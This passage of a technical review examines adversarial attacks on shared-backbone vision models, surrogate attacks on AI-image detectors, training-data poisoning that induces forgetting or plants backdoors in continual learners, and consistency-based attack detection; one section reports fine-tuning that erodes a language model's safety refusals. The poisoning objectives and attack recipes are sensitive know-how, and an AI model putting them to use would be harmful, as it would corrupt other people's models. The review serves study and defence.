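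On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the stealthy attack, which protects the other tasks, did more damage than the unprotected one on all three tasks. The segmentation score, for example, fell from 54.20 to 10.02 under the stealthy attack and to 11.31 under the unprotected one. If both searches had found the best alteration, the unprotected attack would have done at least as much damage, because it can use any alteration the stealthy attack can. Either PGD stopped before finding the best alteration, or a higher loss doesn't always mean a worse score. In both cases the unprotected results understate the damage possible with full access, and protecting the other tasks may reduce that damage more than the results suggest.

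A target task in a shared model isn't much better protected than one with its own model, even though the attacker has to spare the other tasks. Guo and colleagues also attacked separate models, each trained for one task. With a perturbation budget of 4/255 on NYUv2, the segmentation score fell from 43.26 to 15.81 in the separate model and from 46.56 to 18.33 in the shared one.

Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them, prevented much of the damage from the attacks but not all of it. With hand-set weights and a budget of 8/255, the NYUv2 segmentation score under attack was 27.45, compared with 12.96 for the undefended model. An attack on depth raised the error to 69.60, compared with 229.64 for the undefended model. Scores on the non-target tasks were again at least as good as the clean scores in the tables.

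The defended models' clean scores are doubtful, though, because they match the undefended models' scores to two decimal places on all six tasks in the two datasets. Adversarial training changes a model's weights and usually lowers its clean accuracy, so the researchers probably copied the numbers from the undefended models. If the defended model's real clean score on segmentation was 38, the attack lowered it by about 11 points, not 19. The finding that the other tasks kept their performance is more reliable, since a lower clean score would be easier to match.

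The attacks on defended models also seem weaker than they could have been with a better search. On Cityscapes, the hand-weighted attack reduced the segmentation score to 30.29 with a budget of 4/255 but only to 32.56 with 8/255, even though every alteration that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one.

### The attacker has the target's labels, but not its head

An attacker who knows the target task can train their own head on the same backbone and attack that head. Detectors of AI-generated images are a good test case because many consist of a small head on a frozen public backbone. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked such detectors without using the detectors' own heads.

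Their method, the Surrogate Iterative Adversarial Attack (SIAA), starts with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. The attacker passes the images through the detector's backbone, and passes two sentences, one stating that the image is real and the other that it is fake, through CLIP's text encoder. Two new linear layers then map the image features and the sentence features into a common space. Training pulls each image's vector v towards the sentence that is true of it and pushes it away from the false one. To attack a new image, the attacker runs PGD to maximise

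‖v − t_true‖ − ‖v − t_false‖,

where t_true and t_false are the vectors of the two sentences. This moves the image's features away from the right answer and towards the wrong one.

The next table gives the share of correctly classified images that each attack made the detector misclassify. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the backbones were CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin, another vision transformer.

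| Attack | What it uses besides the backbone | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the features away from the clean ones | Nothing | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| The same, after an extra trained linear layer | Labelled images | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| SIAA | Labelled images | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| Ordinary PGD | The detector's real head | 100% | 100% | 62% |

An attacker with labelled images did almost as well as one with the real head. SIAA flipped the CLIP detector's verdict on at least 98% of images, whether the detector's head had one, two or three layers. Training on just 100 real and 100 generated images was enough to flip 98.5%.

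The choice of training images mattered more. The attack's success rate fell to 85% when the attacker's images came from a different dataset than the detector's, and to 70% when the attacker also didn't know how the detector's owner had cropped, blurred and otherwise varied the training images.

SIAA requires knowing the task and having labelled examples of it, as well as knowing the backbone, so Musso and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that knowledge of the backbone alone is enough to undermine a detector. The attack that uses only the backbone, shown in the table's first row, flipped at most half the images. It's also unclear whether the sentences contribute anything, because the study doesn't compare SIAA with running PGD on an ordinary real-or-fake classifier trained on the backbone's features.

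The same approach could work against many hidden tasks. Anyone can download photographs labelled for smiling or gender, for example from CelebA, although Zhe and colleagues assume that the attacker has no labels for the target. An attacker who lacks labels probably doesn't know what the hidden task is, or faces a task so unusual that no one has published data for it. A visitor who guesses that the gate estimates gender could train a gender head on the gate's backbone, then attack it with a weighted loss that protects identification. The visitor would need to be able to read the backbone, as the CF attacker does.

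Zhe and colleagues did not run PGD on the real target head or on a substitute trained with labels, so we can't tell how much more damage an attacker could do with either of those than with the CF attack.

### The attacker has the backbone and the visible tasks

The visible heads are probably the easiest of the CF attacker's requirements to get, because anyone who can read the backbone can work out a linear head from the head's outputs.

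Suppose the service returns a score s = w · B(x) + c for each photograph x. The attacker can compute B(x) on their own computer, so only w and c are unknown. With a ResNet-18's 512 features, that makes 513 unknown numbers, which the attacker can solve for with 513 photographs if none of the resulting equations is redundant. If the service returns a probability p for "yes" instead, the attacker can compute the score as ln(p / (1 − p)). If it returns only "yes" or "no", the attacker has to fit a classifier to the answers, which takes more photographs and recovers the head only approximately.

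Zhe and colleagues don't explain how their black-box attacker fine-tuned the backbone through heads with unknown parameters, but the attacker could have used heads recovered in this way. That would also help explain why black-box access didn't consistently weaken the attack. Zhe and colleagues didn't report black-box results for non-linear heads, which are harder to recover.

Getting the backbone may be much harder, unless it's a public one that the owner left unchanged. Zhe and colleagues argue that owners commonly use public backbones unchanged because fine-tuning is laborious and expensive. This is realistic for some systems. Musso and colleagues say that a frozen backbone with a shallow head has become the usual design for detectors of generated images, partly because it needs less hardware to train.

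The model in the CF experiments appears to be a different case. Zhe and colleagues trained the target classifier themselves, do not mention freezing its backbone, and gave the attacker the resulting parameters. An owner who has trained a backbone privately has no obvious reason to publish it, so an outsider would have to find a leaked copy or extract the parameters from a device that stores them. A phone's owner may be able to extract them if the hidden voice classifier runs on the phone, but a visitor at a gate cannot.

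The experiments therefore give the attacker the access that a frozen public backbone allows, but they use a backbone that the owner trained. This matters because forgetting may differ between the two kinds of backbone.

If the backbone is public and frozen, the attacker has its real parameters. But the usual explanation of forgetting, that fine-tuning upsets a balance between jointly trained tasks, doesn't apply, because the backbone's developers trained it for something else. Fine-tuning it on hair and lipstick could change its features a lot because they start out poorly suited to those tasks, and some of that change would probably harm performance on smiling. Mukhoti and colleagues found that CLIP, a public backbone, does forget when fine-tuned. But the shift might harm performance on smiling much less than it did in the experiments, or push the features further than the pixel budget allows.

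If the owner has fine-tuned the backbone, the usual explanation fits, but the attacker has only the public original to work with. Call it P, and the deployed backbone B. The attacker can fine-tune P on hair and lipstick to get P′, then alter a photograph so that P gives nearly the features P′(x). Two things can go wrong when they submit that photograph to B:

- The same change to the pixels may move B's features in another direction.
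- The shift from P to P′ may mostly reflect P learning about hair and lipstick for the first time. It may have little to do with the features that the owner's training added for smiling.

The attacker could at least submit altered photographs to the service and check that the visible tasks still work, but they couldn't check the hidden task this way. Nobody seems to have tested the CF attack in either situation.

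### The attacker has only the public backbone

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of test for simpler attacks, using 352 image classifiers built from 21 public backbones. Each classifier was trained on one of four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pet breeds or flower species. Each had one or three new layers on top, and training updated either those layers alone or the whole network.

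The researchers then attacked each classifier through other classifiers built on the same backbone, in about 20,000 comparisons. These stand-ins differed from the target in dataset, in the number of new layers, or in which weights the researchers had trained, so the comparisons show which of these details an attacker most needs to know. Whether the owner had trained the whole network or only the new layers mattered most, followed by the dataset. The number of new layers hardly mattered.

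Arakelyan and colleagues also designed an attack that uses no stand-in classifier, only the public backbone. It runs PGD to maximise

1 − cos(B(x), B(x + δ)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the clean and altered feature vectors. The attacker needs no labels and no heads. The Neural Representation Distortion Method, one of the baselines in the CF experiments, is similar but maximises straight-line distance. Using the angle makes some sense for linear heads. Doubling every feature moves the vector a long way but only doubles the score (ignoring the head's constant), so a yes/no answer stays the same, whereas turning the vector can change it.

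Before any alteration, the angle is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack therefore starts from a small random alteration.

Attacks through stand-in classifiers came close to white-box strength when the owner had fine-tuned only the new layers. When the owner had fine-tuned the whole network, they were much weaker, and knowing more about the training hardly helped. The attack on the backbone alone did better than almost all of the stand-ins, and Arakelyan and colleagues describe it as highly effective under both kinds of fine-tuning. Their tabulated success rates combine the two kinds, so they don't show how much protection private fine-tuning gave.

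Those averages varied widely between datasets. Depending on the backbone, the altered images fooled classifiers 64–99% of the time on CIFAR-100, 48–90% on CIFAR-10, 44–50% on pets and 25–50% on flowers.

These numbers may overstate the attack's success, because the formula counts every wrong answer on an altered image, including images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. A bad classifier therefore looks easy to attack. The highest rates on both CIFAR datasets belong to backbones pretrained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, and those may have produced poor classifiers. Three of these backbones differ in architecture or pretraining data but have exactly the same rate on flowers, 24.91%, so something other than the attack probably determined that number.

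The comparison with black-box attacks is also weak. Arakelyan and colleagues report that their method outperformed a strong query-based attack, which tests alterations on the target and keeps those that work. But they limited that attack to 10 queries per image, and they say such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

They also claim that having the backbone's weights helps an attacker as much as knowing everything else about how the owner trained the model. To test this, they trained two sets of classifiers that differed only in batch size, the number of images per training step. They used one set to attack the other, and an attack using only the backbone did about as well or better. However, both sets started from the same public backbone, so the attacker who supposedly lacked the weights had closely related ones. A fairer reading is that knowing the fine-tuning details adds little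 once an attacker has the backbone.

Musso and colleagues measured this more cleanly by counting only images that the detector had classified correctly. The feature-pushing attack from Arakelyan and colleagues, shown in the first row of their results, flipped between 28% and 51% of these images.

The attack left two of the three detectors almost useless, even though these rates are small compared with SIAA's. A detector's AUC is the probability that it rates a random generated image as more likely to be fake than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The attack reduced the AUC from 0.88 to 0.54 for CLIP, from 0.79 to 0.47 for Swin, and from 0.83 to 0.63 for DINOv2.

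SIAA lowered the AUC to 0.00 for CLIP and Swin, so the detectors ranked the altered images backwards. As with CF delta, a reversed ranking still carries information. The attacker who knew less about the model therefore lowered the AUC less, but also left less information in the detectors' rankings.

DINOv2 may not resist attacks as well on other tasks. Musso and colleagues attribute its resistance to a smoother loss and to features that depend more on the structure of objects than on texture. But even PGD with the detector's real head flipped only 62% of images, which is low for an undefended network with this budget, and the search ran for only 14 steps. Pulfer and colleagues almost completely broke classification on a small version of DINOv2 with a similar feature-pushing attack. The real-or-fake task may be harder to attack on this backbone, or the attack may only have needed more steps.

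Each target model in these two studies performed only one task. In the CF experiments, similar attacks damaged every task, so a visitor who used this attack at the gate could distort the secret age estimate but might also fail to get in.

### The attacker doesn't have the backbone

If the attacker can't identify the backbone, they have to make the alterations on some other model. Musso and colleagues tested this by running SIAA on one backbone and submitting the images to detectors built on another. About 56% of the alterations made on CLIP fooled the Swin detector, and about the same share of those made on Swin fooled the CLIP detector. Alterations made on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector in 31% of cases and the Swin detector in 28%. Only 8–10% of those made on CLIP or Swin fooled the DINOv2 detector. These attackers still had labelled examples of the task, so someone attacking a hidden task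 would probably do worse.

How well an attack transfers depends partly on the stand-in model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 image models and found that image alterations made using adversarially trained models transferred better than those made using standard ones. An attacker can use an adversarially trained stand-in whether or not the target has any defence.

The CF attack probably wouldn't stay stealthy under this kind of transfer. It works by moving the photograph's features toward a particular point where the hair and lipstick heads still give the right answers. Two separately trained backbones arrange their features differently, so a point that keeps the hair head correct in one has no fixed counterpart in the other. The altered photograph might still disrupt the second model, but nothing in the method would keep the visible tasks accurate there.

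### Can an attacker find out that a hidden task exists?

A cautious visitor could use the CF attack without knowing whether the gate has a hidden task, but a visitor who could check first would know whether the attack was worth the effort. They could also look for labelled data and train a substitute head, which may well work better than forgetting.

In the closest research, Abascal and colleagues test whether a shared backbone has learned a suspected task. They measure how closely related the feature vectors of a few samples are, either by how much each feature varies across the samples or by the average size of the inner product between pairs of vectors.

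In an experiment close to the running example, Abascal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 20 of CelebA's facial attributes, left out the other 20, and tried to tell the two groups apart. They did the same for a language model that recognised the topics of posts on Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions. The table gives the accuracy of the inner-product test, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

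| Suspected task | With the owner's training samples | With fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Facial attribute | 68.9% | 52.5% |
| Stack Overflow topic | 87% | 85.9% |

A visitor doesn't have the owner's training photographs, so the relevant figure for faces is 52.5%, barely better than chance. The attacker did slightly better with a stricter threshold that flagged only the highest-scoring tenth of cases, catching 13.5% of the attributes used in training and wrongly flagging 6.6% of the others. A flag at that threshold is weak evidence of a hidden task.

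A simplified model from the same paper suggests why faces are harder than text. It replaces the backbone with a plain average of N samples from each of T tasks, where each sample is a list of d numbers. The attacker's statistic is zero on average for a task that played no part. For a task that did, it averages

- (d/T)(σ_b² + σ_w²/N) with the owner's training samples;
- (d/T) σ_b² with fresh samples.

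σ_b² measures how much the tasks differ from one another, and σ_w² measures how much samples vary within one task. With fresh samples, all the evidence comes from differences between tasks. Posts about different programming topics contain different words, so σ_b² is large. A face classifier uses much the same photographs for every attribute, so σ_b² should be small, which fits the near-chance result. The model in this analysis is far simpler than a neural network, so this is only a plausible explanation.

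The attacker also has to propose a candidate for the hidden task and supply samples of it, and they might never think of an unusual one. They need the backbone's feature vectors too, which a gate that only opens or stays shut doesn't provide.

The test is even less useful against a frozen public backbone. It detects traces that training on a task leaves in the backbone, but an owner who freezes the backbone and trains only a hidden head leaves none. An attacker who downloads all of the backbone's parameters still learns nothing from them about which heads the owner has attached.

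## Can an attacker make the deployed model itself forget?

An attacker who can tamper with an owner's training data can make the owner's model forget. Almost all the evidence comes from continual learning, where one model is trained on a sequence of tasks while trying to preserve its performance on earlier ones. Most of the experiments used handwritten digits or very small photographs, and none of the experiments described here used a multi-task face classifier.

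### How the poison works

Suppose the owner of the face classifier adds an eyeglasses task by fine-tuning the backbone on photographs from the internet. Each training step changes the smiling loss by roughly −η g_smile · g_glasses, where η is the learning rate and g_smile and g_glasses are the gradients of the two tasks' losses with respect to the backbone's weights.

With clean data, this dot product depends on how the two tasks happen to interact. But g_glasses is computed from the photographs, so an attacker who can alter them can look for a change δ that makes the product as negative as possible. The smiling loss then rises while the glasses loss falls, and the training run looks normal to the owner.

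The poison's share of the data matters a great deal. Say that clean photographs contribute +1 each to the dot product on average, and that 5% of the photographs are poisoned. The poisoned ones then have to contribute less than −19 each before the total turns negative. If the attacker can poison everything, any value below zero will do. (If the clean data already harms the old task, the poison only has to add to the harm.)

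A real fine-tuning run takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. The attacker's full problem therefore has two levels:

choose δ to maximise L_smile(θ(δ)),

where θ(δ) stands for the parameters that the owner ends up with after minimising the glasses loss on the poisoned photographs. Solving this exactly would mean differentiating through the whole training run, which is far too expensive for a deep network. Published attacks approximate it in different ways.

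### False memories and targeted forgetting

The early attacks were aimed at models that already had some protection against forgetting. A common one is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which estimates how important each parameter was to the earlier tasks and then penalises changes to the important ones. The training loss becomes

L_new(θ) + λ Σ I_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²,

where θ*_i is the parameter's value after the previous task, I_i is its importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

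Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, planted a "false memory" in an EWC model. All five tasks were to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels rearranged differently in each task after the first. They left the first task's training images clean, but in the other four tasks they put a small grey square in the corner of 1% of the training images and labelled those images "0". The model learned to label images with the square "0", even in the first task. When half of that task's test images had the square, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 68.6%.

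Without the square, accuracy on the first task stayed at 98%, so the model hadn't forgotten it. This is a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces wrong answers when a chosen pattern appears, and the attacker still has to put the pattern on every image they want misread. The reported accuracies imply that the model still got about 39% of the marked images right. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) extended the method to patterns that people can't see and applied it to generative replay, a protection in which a second network produces imitations of old images for the model to rehearse.

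In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (2022), Han, Choi and colleagues caused forgetting on ordinary, unmarked images. They trained a small network to add noise to the new task's training images. To train it, they repeatedly updated a copy of the classifier on the noisy images and adjusted the noise to raise the copy's loss on one chosen old task. A penalty discouraged changes to the copy's outputs on the other old tasks.

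On five tasks with rearranged digits, poisoning the last task reduced an EWC model's accuracy on the first from 90.3% to 60.1%. Random noise reduced it only to 86.6%. With synaptic intelligence, a similar protection that estimates importance differently, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 51.9%. No other task lost more than 2.5 points with either method. Both poisoned models did worse on the first task than an unprotected network trained on clean data, which scored 80.6%.

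This is the training-time equivalent of stealth, but the attacker needed the data for every task and the current classifier. The results were also much less clear when each task was to tell two digits apart, because the EWC model scored only 43% on the first task even without poison, and 38% with it.

### Poison with correct labels

A simple way to make a model forget is to slip old-task images with wrong labels into the new data. An owner who looks through the glasses photographs might well notice smiling faces labelled "not smiling", though. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, replace them with less conspicuous images that have nearly the same effect on the gradient. They alter images from the new task, keep the correct labels, and

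minimise distance( ∇L(x_new + δ, y_new), ∇L(x_old, y_wrong) ),

where both gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. If the two gradients match, a training step on the altered glasses photograph changes the model just as a step on the mislabelled smiling face would.

Liu and Ditzler search for the perturbation δ with projected gradient descent (PGD), limiting how much each pixel can change. After each round, they train the model on the poisoned data and search again, so that δ keeps working as the model's parameters change.

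To carry out PACOL, the attacker needs some old images to compute the gradient that the attack copies, although none of these images go into the training set. In the strongest version, the attacker also has the model's parameters, while in the weakest they don't even know its architecture and train a substitute model on similar data.

The table gives percent accuracy on the first of five tasks after the attacker poisoned 3% of the data for the last two tasks. The models used generative replay.

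| Dataset | No poison | Mislabelled old images | PACOL, parameters known | PACOL, architecture unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotated differently in each task | 93.3 | 22.4 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| Digits, two per task | 87.1 | 8.9 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| House numbers, two digits per task | 71.0 | 20.1 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes per task | 78.3 | 71.9 | 76.3 | 76.2 |

PACOL was most damaging on pairs of handwritten digits, where raising the poison to 5% reduced accuracy to 65.7%. On CIFAR-10, the only dataset here with photographs of varied objects, it lowered accuracy by about two points. Knowing the model's parameters made little difference, so an attacker with a substitute model may do about as well.

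Mislabelled images were far more damaging than PACOL on the three digit datasets. One likely reason is that they produce larger gradients. If a model is confident about an old image, the wrong label gives a very high loss and therefore a large gradient. A slightly altered image with the right label may be able to match the direction of that gradient but not its length. For house numbers and CIFAR-10, Liu and Ditzler used a distance that ignores length. The shorter gradient probably makes the attack much weaker when only a few percent of the data is poisoned.

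### Attacking without the old data

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad et al., 2023) removes the need for old data. The target model has a shared backbone with a separate head for each task, so it is the closest of these models to the face classifier. The attacker has the complete current model and the data for the next task, but doesn't know how the owner protects the model against forgetting.

The attacker first reconstructs stand-ins for the old data from the model itself, using another search over pixels. The goal is to find images that an old head assigns to a chosen class, and extra terms favour images that look natural and produce features similar to those from training.

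The attacker then chooses the alteration δ to the new task's images that will

maximise L_old(θ(δ)) − μ L_new(θ(δ)),

where L_old is the loss on the reconstructed images and L_new is the loss on the clean new images. With μ = 0, the attacker cares only about forgetting, and Abbasi and colleagues call this version "reckless". The "cautious" version has a positive μ, which helps the new task work in case the owner checks it. To keep the computation manageable, the attack looks only one training step ahead each time it evaluates the objective.

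The next table shows results for an EWC model on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with the last task poisoned. The budget is given as a fraction of the full brightness range, and the forgetting column shows how many accuracy points the old tasks lost on average.

| Training data for the last task | Budget | Forgetting | Accuracy on the last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 5.2 | 68.3 |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 5.1 | 67.0 |
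| Cautious attack | 0.1 | 9.5 | 58.8 |
| Reckless attack | 0.1 | 12.6 | 51.0 |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 12.2 | 57.5 |
| Cautious attack | 0.3 | 24.7 | 42.2 |
| Reckless attack | 0.3 | 29.1 | 25.5 |

The two budgets allow large changes, about 26 and 77 per pixel on the 0–255 scale, compared with 8 in the CF experiments. At the larger budget, random noise alone more than doubled the forgetting, so only part of the damage comes from careful design. The results at the smaller budget, 0.1, are more convincing, because random noise made no difference there and the reckless attack still more than doubled the forgetting. The cautious attack was not very well hidden, though, since it lowered performance on the new task by 26 points at the larger budget.

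Deleting the old data did not protect the owner. At the larger budget, the attack caused about as much forgetting with reconstructed images (28.8 points) as with the real ones (28.2 points). With a cruder reconstruction, it still caused 23.6 points of forgetting.

The search probably doesn't find the most damaging poison. Abbasi and colleagues tested five protections on three datasets, and in six of the fifteen combinations at the larger budget, the cautious attack caused more forgetting than the reckless one. A perfect search would never produce this result, because the reckless attacker could always use the cautious attacker's poison. All five protections were penalties similar to EWC, so the experiments don't show how well the attack works against a model that rehearses old examples.

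An attacker without the smiling head couldn't use BrainWash against the smiling task, because both the reconstruction and the objective need that head. But *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can do damage without seeing the model. The attacker in that paper has the data for one task and applies a standard image corruption, such as blur, without changing any labels.

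Corrupting only half of a task's classes often did more harm than corrupting all of them, presumably because the network learned to tell the classes apart by the corruption rather than by their content. A model trained with Li and Hoiem's Learning without Forgetting learned CIFAR-10 as five successive pairs of classes. Corrupting one class in the third pair lowered final accuracy on the earlier pairs from 62.3% to 43.8%, and on the later pairs from 63.9% to 50.2%. The same poison did not harm the other classes when the model learned all ten classes at once.

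This attack is simple but needs a lot of poisoned data. Corrupting 80% of the images in the affected classes was much less effective than corrupting all of them. Stored examples of old tasks also counteracted the attack, because they made the training more like learning all the tasks at once.

*Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani, 2026) describes how an insider can exploit the rehearsal of old examples. The insider changes no data and only influences which stored examples the model rehearses. With plain replay on CIFAR-10, this reduced final accuracy from 50.4% to 29.3%.

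### Stopping a later task from being learned

Kluss and Bunzel instead consider an attacker who poisons the data so that the model fails to learn a new task, even if the task arrives after the poison. They call such poison a learning blocker, and the result catastrophic learning if the model also forgets what it already knew. They say they know of no earlier research on attacks that target how a model learns new tasks, but Pawlak and colleagues had reported damage to later tasks a year before.

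Kluss and Bunzel trained models on ten classes, one class at a time. They used three continual-learning methods:

- iCaRL keeps a few examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose stored examples have the closest average features.
- ER-ACE also rehearses stored examples, with a loss that treats them separately from new data.
- DER adds a new feature extractor for each class and freezes the old ones.

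The six attacks differ in what the attacker changes. In the table, the victim is the class that the attacker wants the model to fail to learn. The results are for CIFAR-10, where the victim always came directly after the other class involved.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Effect on the victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label-Exchange | Gives the earlier class's images the victim's label | Up to 40 points lower with DER; strong drops with the other two, except for one class |
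| Full-Tensor-Exchange | Puts the victim's images under the earlier class's label | Little change or a gain with DER; some drops with the other two |
| Attraction-Coincident | Alters the victim's own images to resemble the earlier class | Near zero |
| Repulsion-Coincident | Alters the victim's own images to look less like the earlier class | Near zero, with one exception |
| Attraction-Preceding | Alters the earlier class's images to resemble the victim | Mixed |
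| Repulsion-Preceding | Alters the earlier class's images to look less like the victim | Mixed |

The first two attacks teach the model something that contradicts what it must learn later. In a digit classifier, for example, the attacker labels every "2" as "9" before the model learns real "9"s. The other four use PGD to make smaller changes and leave the labels alone. Attraction is meant to put two classes so close together in feature space that the model can't separate them. Repulsion is meant to push them so far apart that learning the victim would require a large parameter change, which the protection against forgetting resists.

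On handwritten digits, with iCaRL only, Label-Exchange lowered the victim's accuracy for every pair of classes that Kluss and Bunzel tried, by up to 62 points. Full-Tensor-Exchange lowered it by up to 60 points. Full-Tensor-Exchange worked best when the first class in the sequence contained images of a much later one, and had less effect when the two classes were close together in the sequence. On CIFAR-10, it also increased forgetting with all three methods, to as much as about 25%.

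The subtler Preceding attacks were unreliable. With Attraction-Preceding, DER learned the victim as well as usual. ER-ACE did slightly worse in five of eight cases but more than 20 points better in another, and iCaRL improved in five of eight. Repulsion-Preceding lowered the victim's accuracy with DER in four of eight cases, and Kluss and Bunzel report that the largest reduction for any method was about 10 points. The attack also tended to reduce forgetting. The clearest damage was to the earlier class, whose accuracy fell by up to 70 points. An owner who tested that class would therefore see a problem before the victim arrived.

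These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Label-Exchange clearly stops the model from learning a later class, but the attacker has to replace all the labels for a class, which anyone looking at the images would notice. The Coincident attacks poison the victim's own data, so they aren't evidence that earlier poison can block later learning. The two attacks that change neither the labels nor the victim's data had mixed results.

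The near-zero accuracies under the Coincident attacks also need an explanation. On average, the attacker altered only 43–46% of the victim's 5,000 training images. That leaves more than 2,600 clean images with correct labels, which should be enough for a network to learn something about the class. It's unclear, too, how Attraction and Repulsion differed in practice. The published formulas for both use the same PGD step, which moves towards the other class's label, and differ only in which of the resulting images the attacker keeps.

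Kluss and Bunzel report 4,480 runs, although the rows of their table add up to 4,500. Each combination of classes, attack and method had ten runs with poison and ten without for comparison, so the averages should be fairly stable. But the tests used only two small datasets, and the models learned the classes in each in a fixed order, so the results may depend on which classes followed one another.

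Label-Exchange may not work against the face classifier. It works because all ten classes share one classifier, so an attacker can train it to label the wrong images "9" before the real ones arrive. A new task on a shared backbone usually gets its own head, which doesn't exist when the earlier poison arrives. The poison would have to act through the backbone's features, as the Preceding attacks do. DER's results are even less informative here, because DER doesn't keep a single shared backbone.

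### Forgetting can also remove an attack

A model learns a backdoor and can therefore forget it. Clean training data doesn't contain the backdoor's pattern, and nothing in the loss preserves the model's response to it.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) planted three well-known types of backdoor in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks. They then trained the model on the other four tasks with clean data, using the Learning without Forgetting method. All three backdoors worked at first but failed after two or three new tasks.

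This seems to contradict Umer and colleagues, who argued that a model protected against forgetting would also retain false memories. But in their experiments with rearranged digits, the last task always contained poison, so they measured the backdoor before any clean training could weaken it.

Guo and colleagues recently found that whether a backdoor survives later training depends on where in the network it sits. When they placed it in parts that later training hardly changes, it usually still worked on about 90% or more of marked images after all the tasks, and on 82% in the worst case. This roughly matches the simplified model of Masip and colleagues, in which a pattern that never occurs in the new data stays unchanged. In a real network, many patterns share the same parameters, so clean training can disturb a backdoor by accident, but an owner can't rely on this to remove one.

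### Safety training in language models

Fine-tuning can also weaken a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *MetaDefense*, Jiang and Pan (2025) gave LLaMA-2-7B, an openly available model, ordinary safety training and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to 38.8% of plainly worded harmful requests, compared with 78.8% for a version without the safety training. With their defence, which trains the model to check both the request and its own partial answer for harm, the rate was 1.0%. For requests disguised in ways that the safety training hadn't covered, the rates were 59–78% without the defence and 2–7% with it.

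Only part of this is forgetting. The hundred harmful examples directly trained the model to comply, which is new learning, and the 38.8% doesn't separate the two effects. Jiang and Pan cite earlier studies in which training on only harmless data also weakened safety, which is closer to forgetting in the sense used here. But harmless examples still reward the model for answering, which may itself conflict with refusing. The low rates with the defence don't prove that the original refusals survived, because the added checks can stop harmful answers that the model would otherwise have given.

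## How could such an attack be detected?

Owners usually notice a failing model because its accuracy drops, but the CF attack preserves accuracy on the visible tasks and can even improve it, so an alarm based on those tasks won't go off. The hidden task is also difficult to monitor, because the gate's operator can see the hidden head's outputs but has no correct labels for the people walking up to the gate. If half of all visitors are smiling and the attack reverses every answer, half of the answers will still be "yes".

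The owner therefore needs a sign of the attack that is visible without labels. One candidate is disagreement between tasks.

### Two views of the same scene

Some tasks describe the same thing in different ways, so their outputs should be consistent. At the outline of a car, for example, a depth map should show a jump in distance, and a segmentation map should change from "car" to "road". *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner et al., 2022) describes a detector based on this consistency, for a model with one shared ResNet-18 backbone and separate depth and segmentation heads. The detector extracts edges from the image and both outputs, compares them in pairs, and raises an alarm if at least two of the three pairs match less well than their thresholds allow.

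The table shows the percentage of images that triggered the alarm, with thresholds that wrongly flag 5% of clean images. KITTI and Cityscapes are datasets of street scenes. Strength is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on the 0–255 scale.

| Change to the image | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, KITTI | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 |
| PGD, Cityscapes | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
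| Random noise, KITTI | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 |

On KITTI, the detector was no better than chance against the weakest of these PGD attacks. It also flagged harmless random noise more often than PGD at strengths 2 to 8. It therefore seems to respond to degraded images in general, and a dirty lens might set it off. The system processes 20 images per second, so even a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about one false alarm every second, which would be a nuisance in a car.

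Klingner and colleagues also tried an attack that rewarded matching edges while damaging both tasks. Detection barely changed, going from 74% to 76–77% at strength 8 on KITTI. They suggest that it is hard to make the outputs wrong while keeping their edges in line with the image.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, wanted a check that would also catch changes to a small part of an image. They compare object detection, which draws a labelled box around each object, with instance segmentation, which marks each object's pixels. A box and a mask match if they overlap enough and have the same label. If the detector finds N_det objects, the segmentation model finds N_seg, and M of them match, then

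C_det = M / N_det and C_seg = M / N_seg.

The consistency score C is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg).

Suppose the detector finds 8 objects in a clean image, the segmentation model finds 10, and 7 match. The score is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 20 objects, and only 2 match the segmentation model's 10, the score falls to 4/30, or 0.13. An image counts as attacked if its score is below a chosen threshold.

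Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images from BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes. They paired each of six object detectors with each of five segmentation models and attacked one model at a time, using 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255, twice that of the CF experiments. They measured performance by AUC, here the probability that a random attacked image has a lower consistency score than a random clean one. The AUC was above 85% for all 30 pairs, above 95% for most, and 99.9% for the best.

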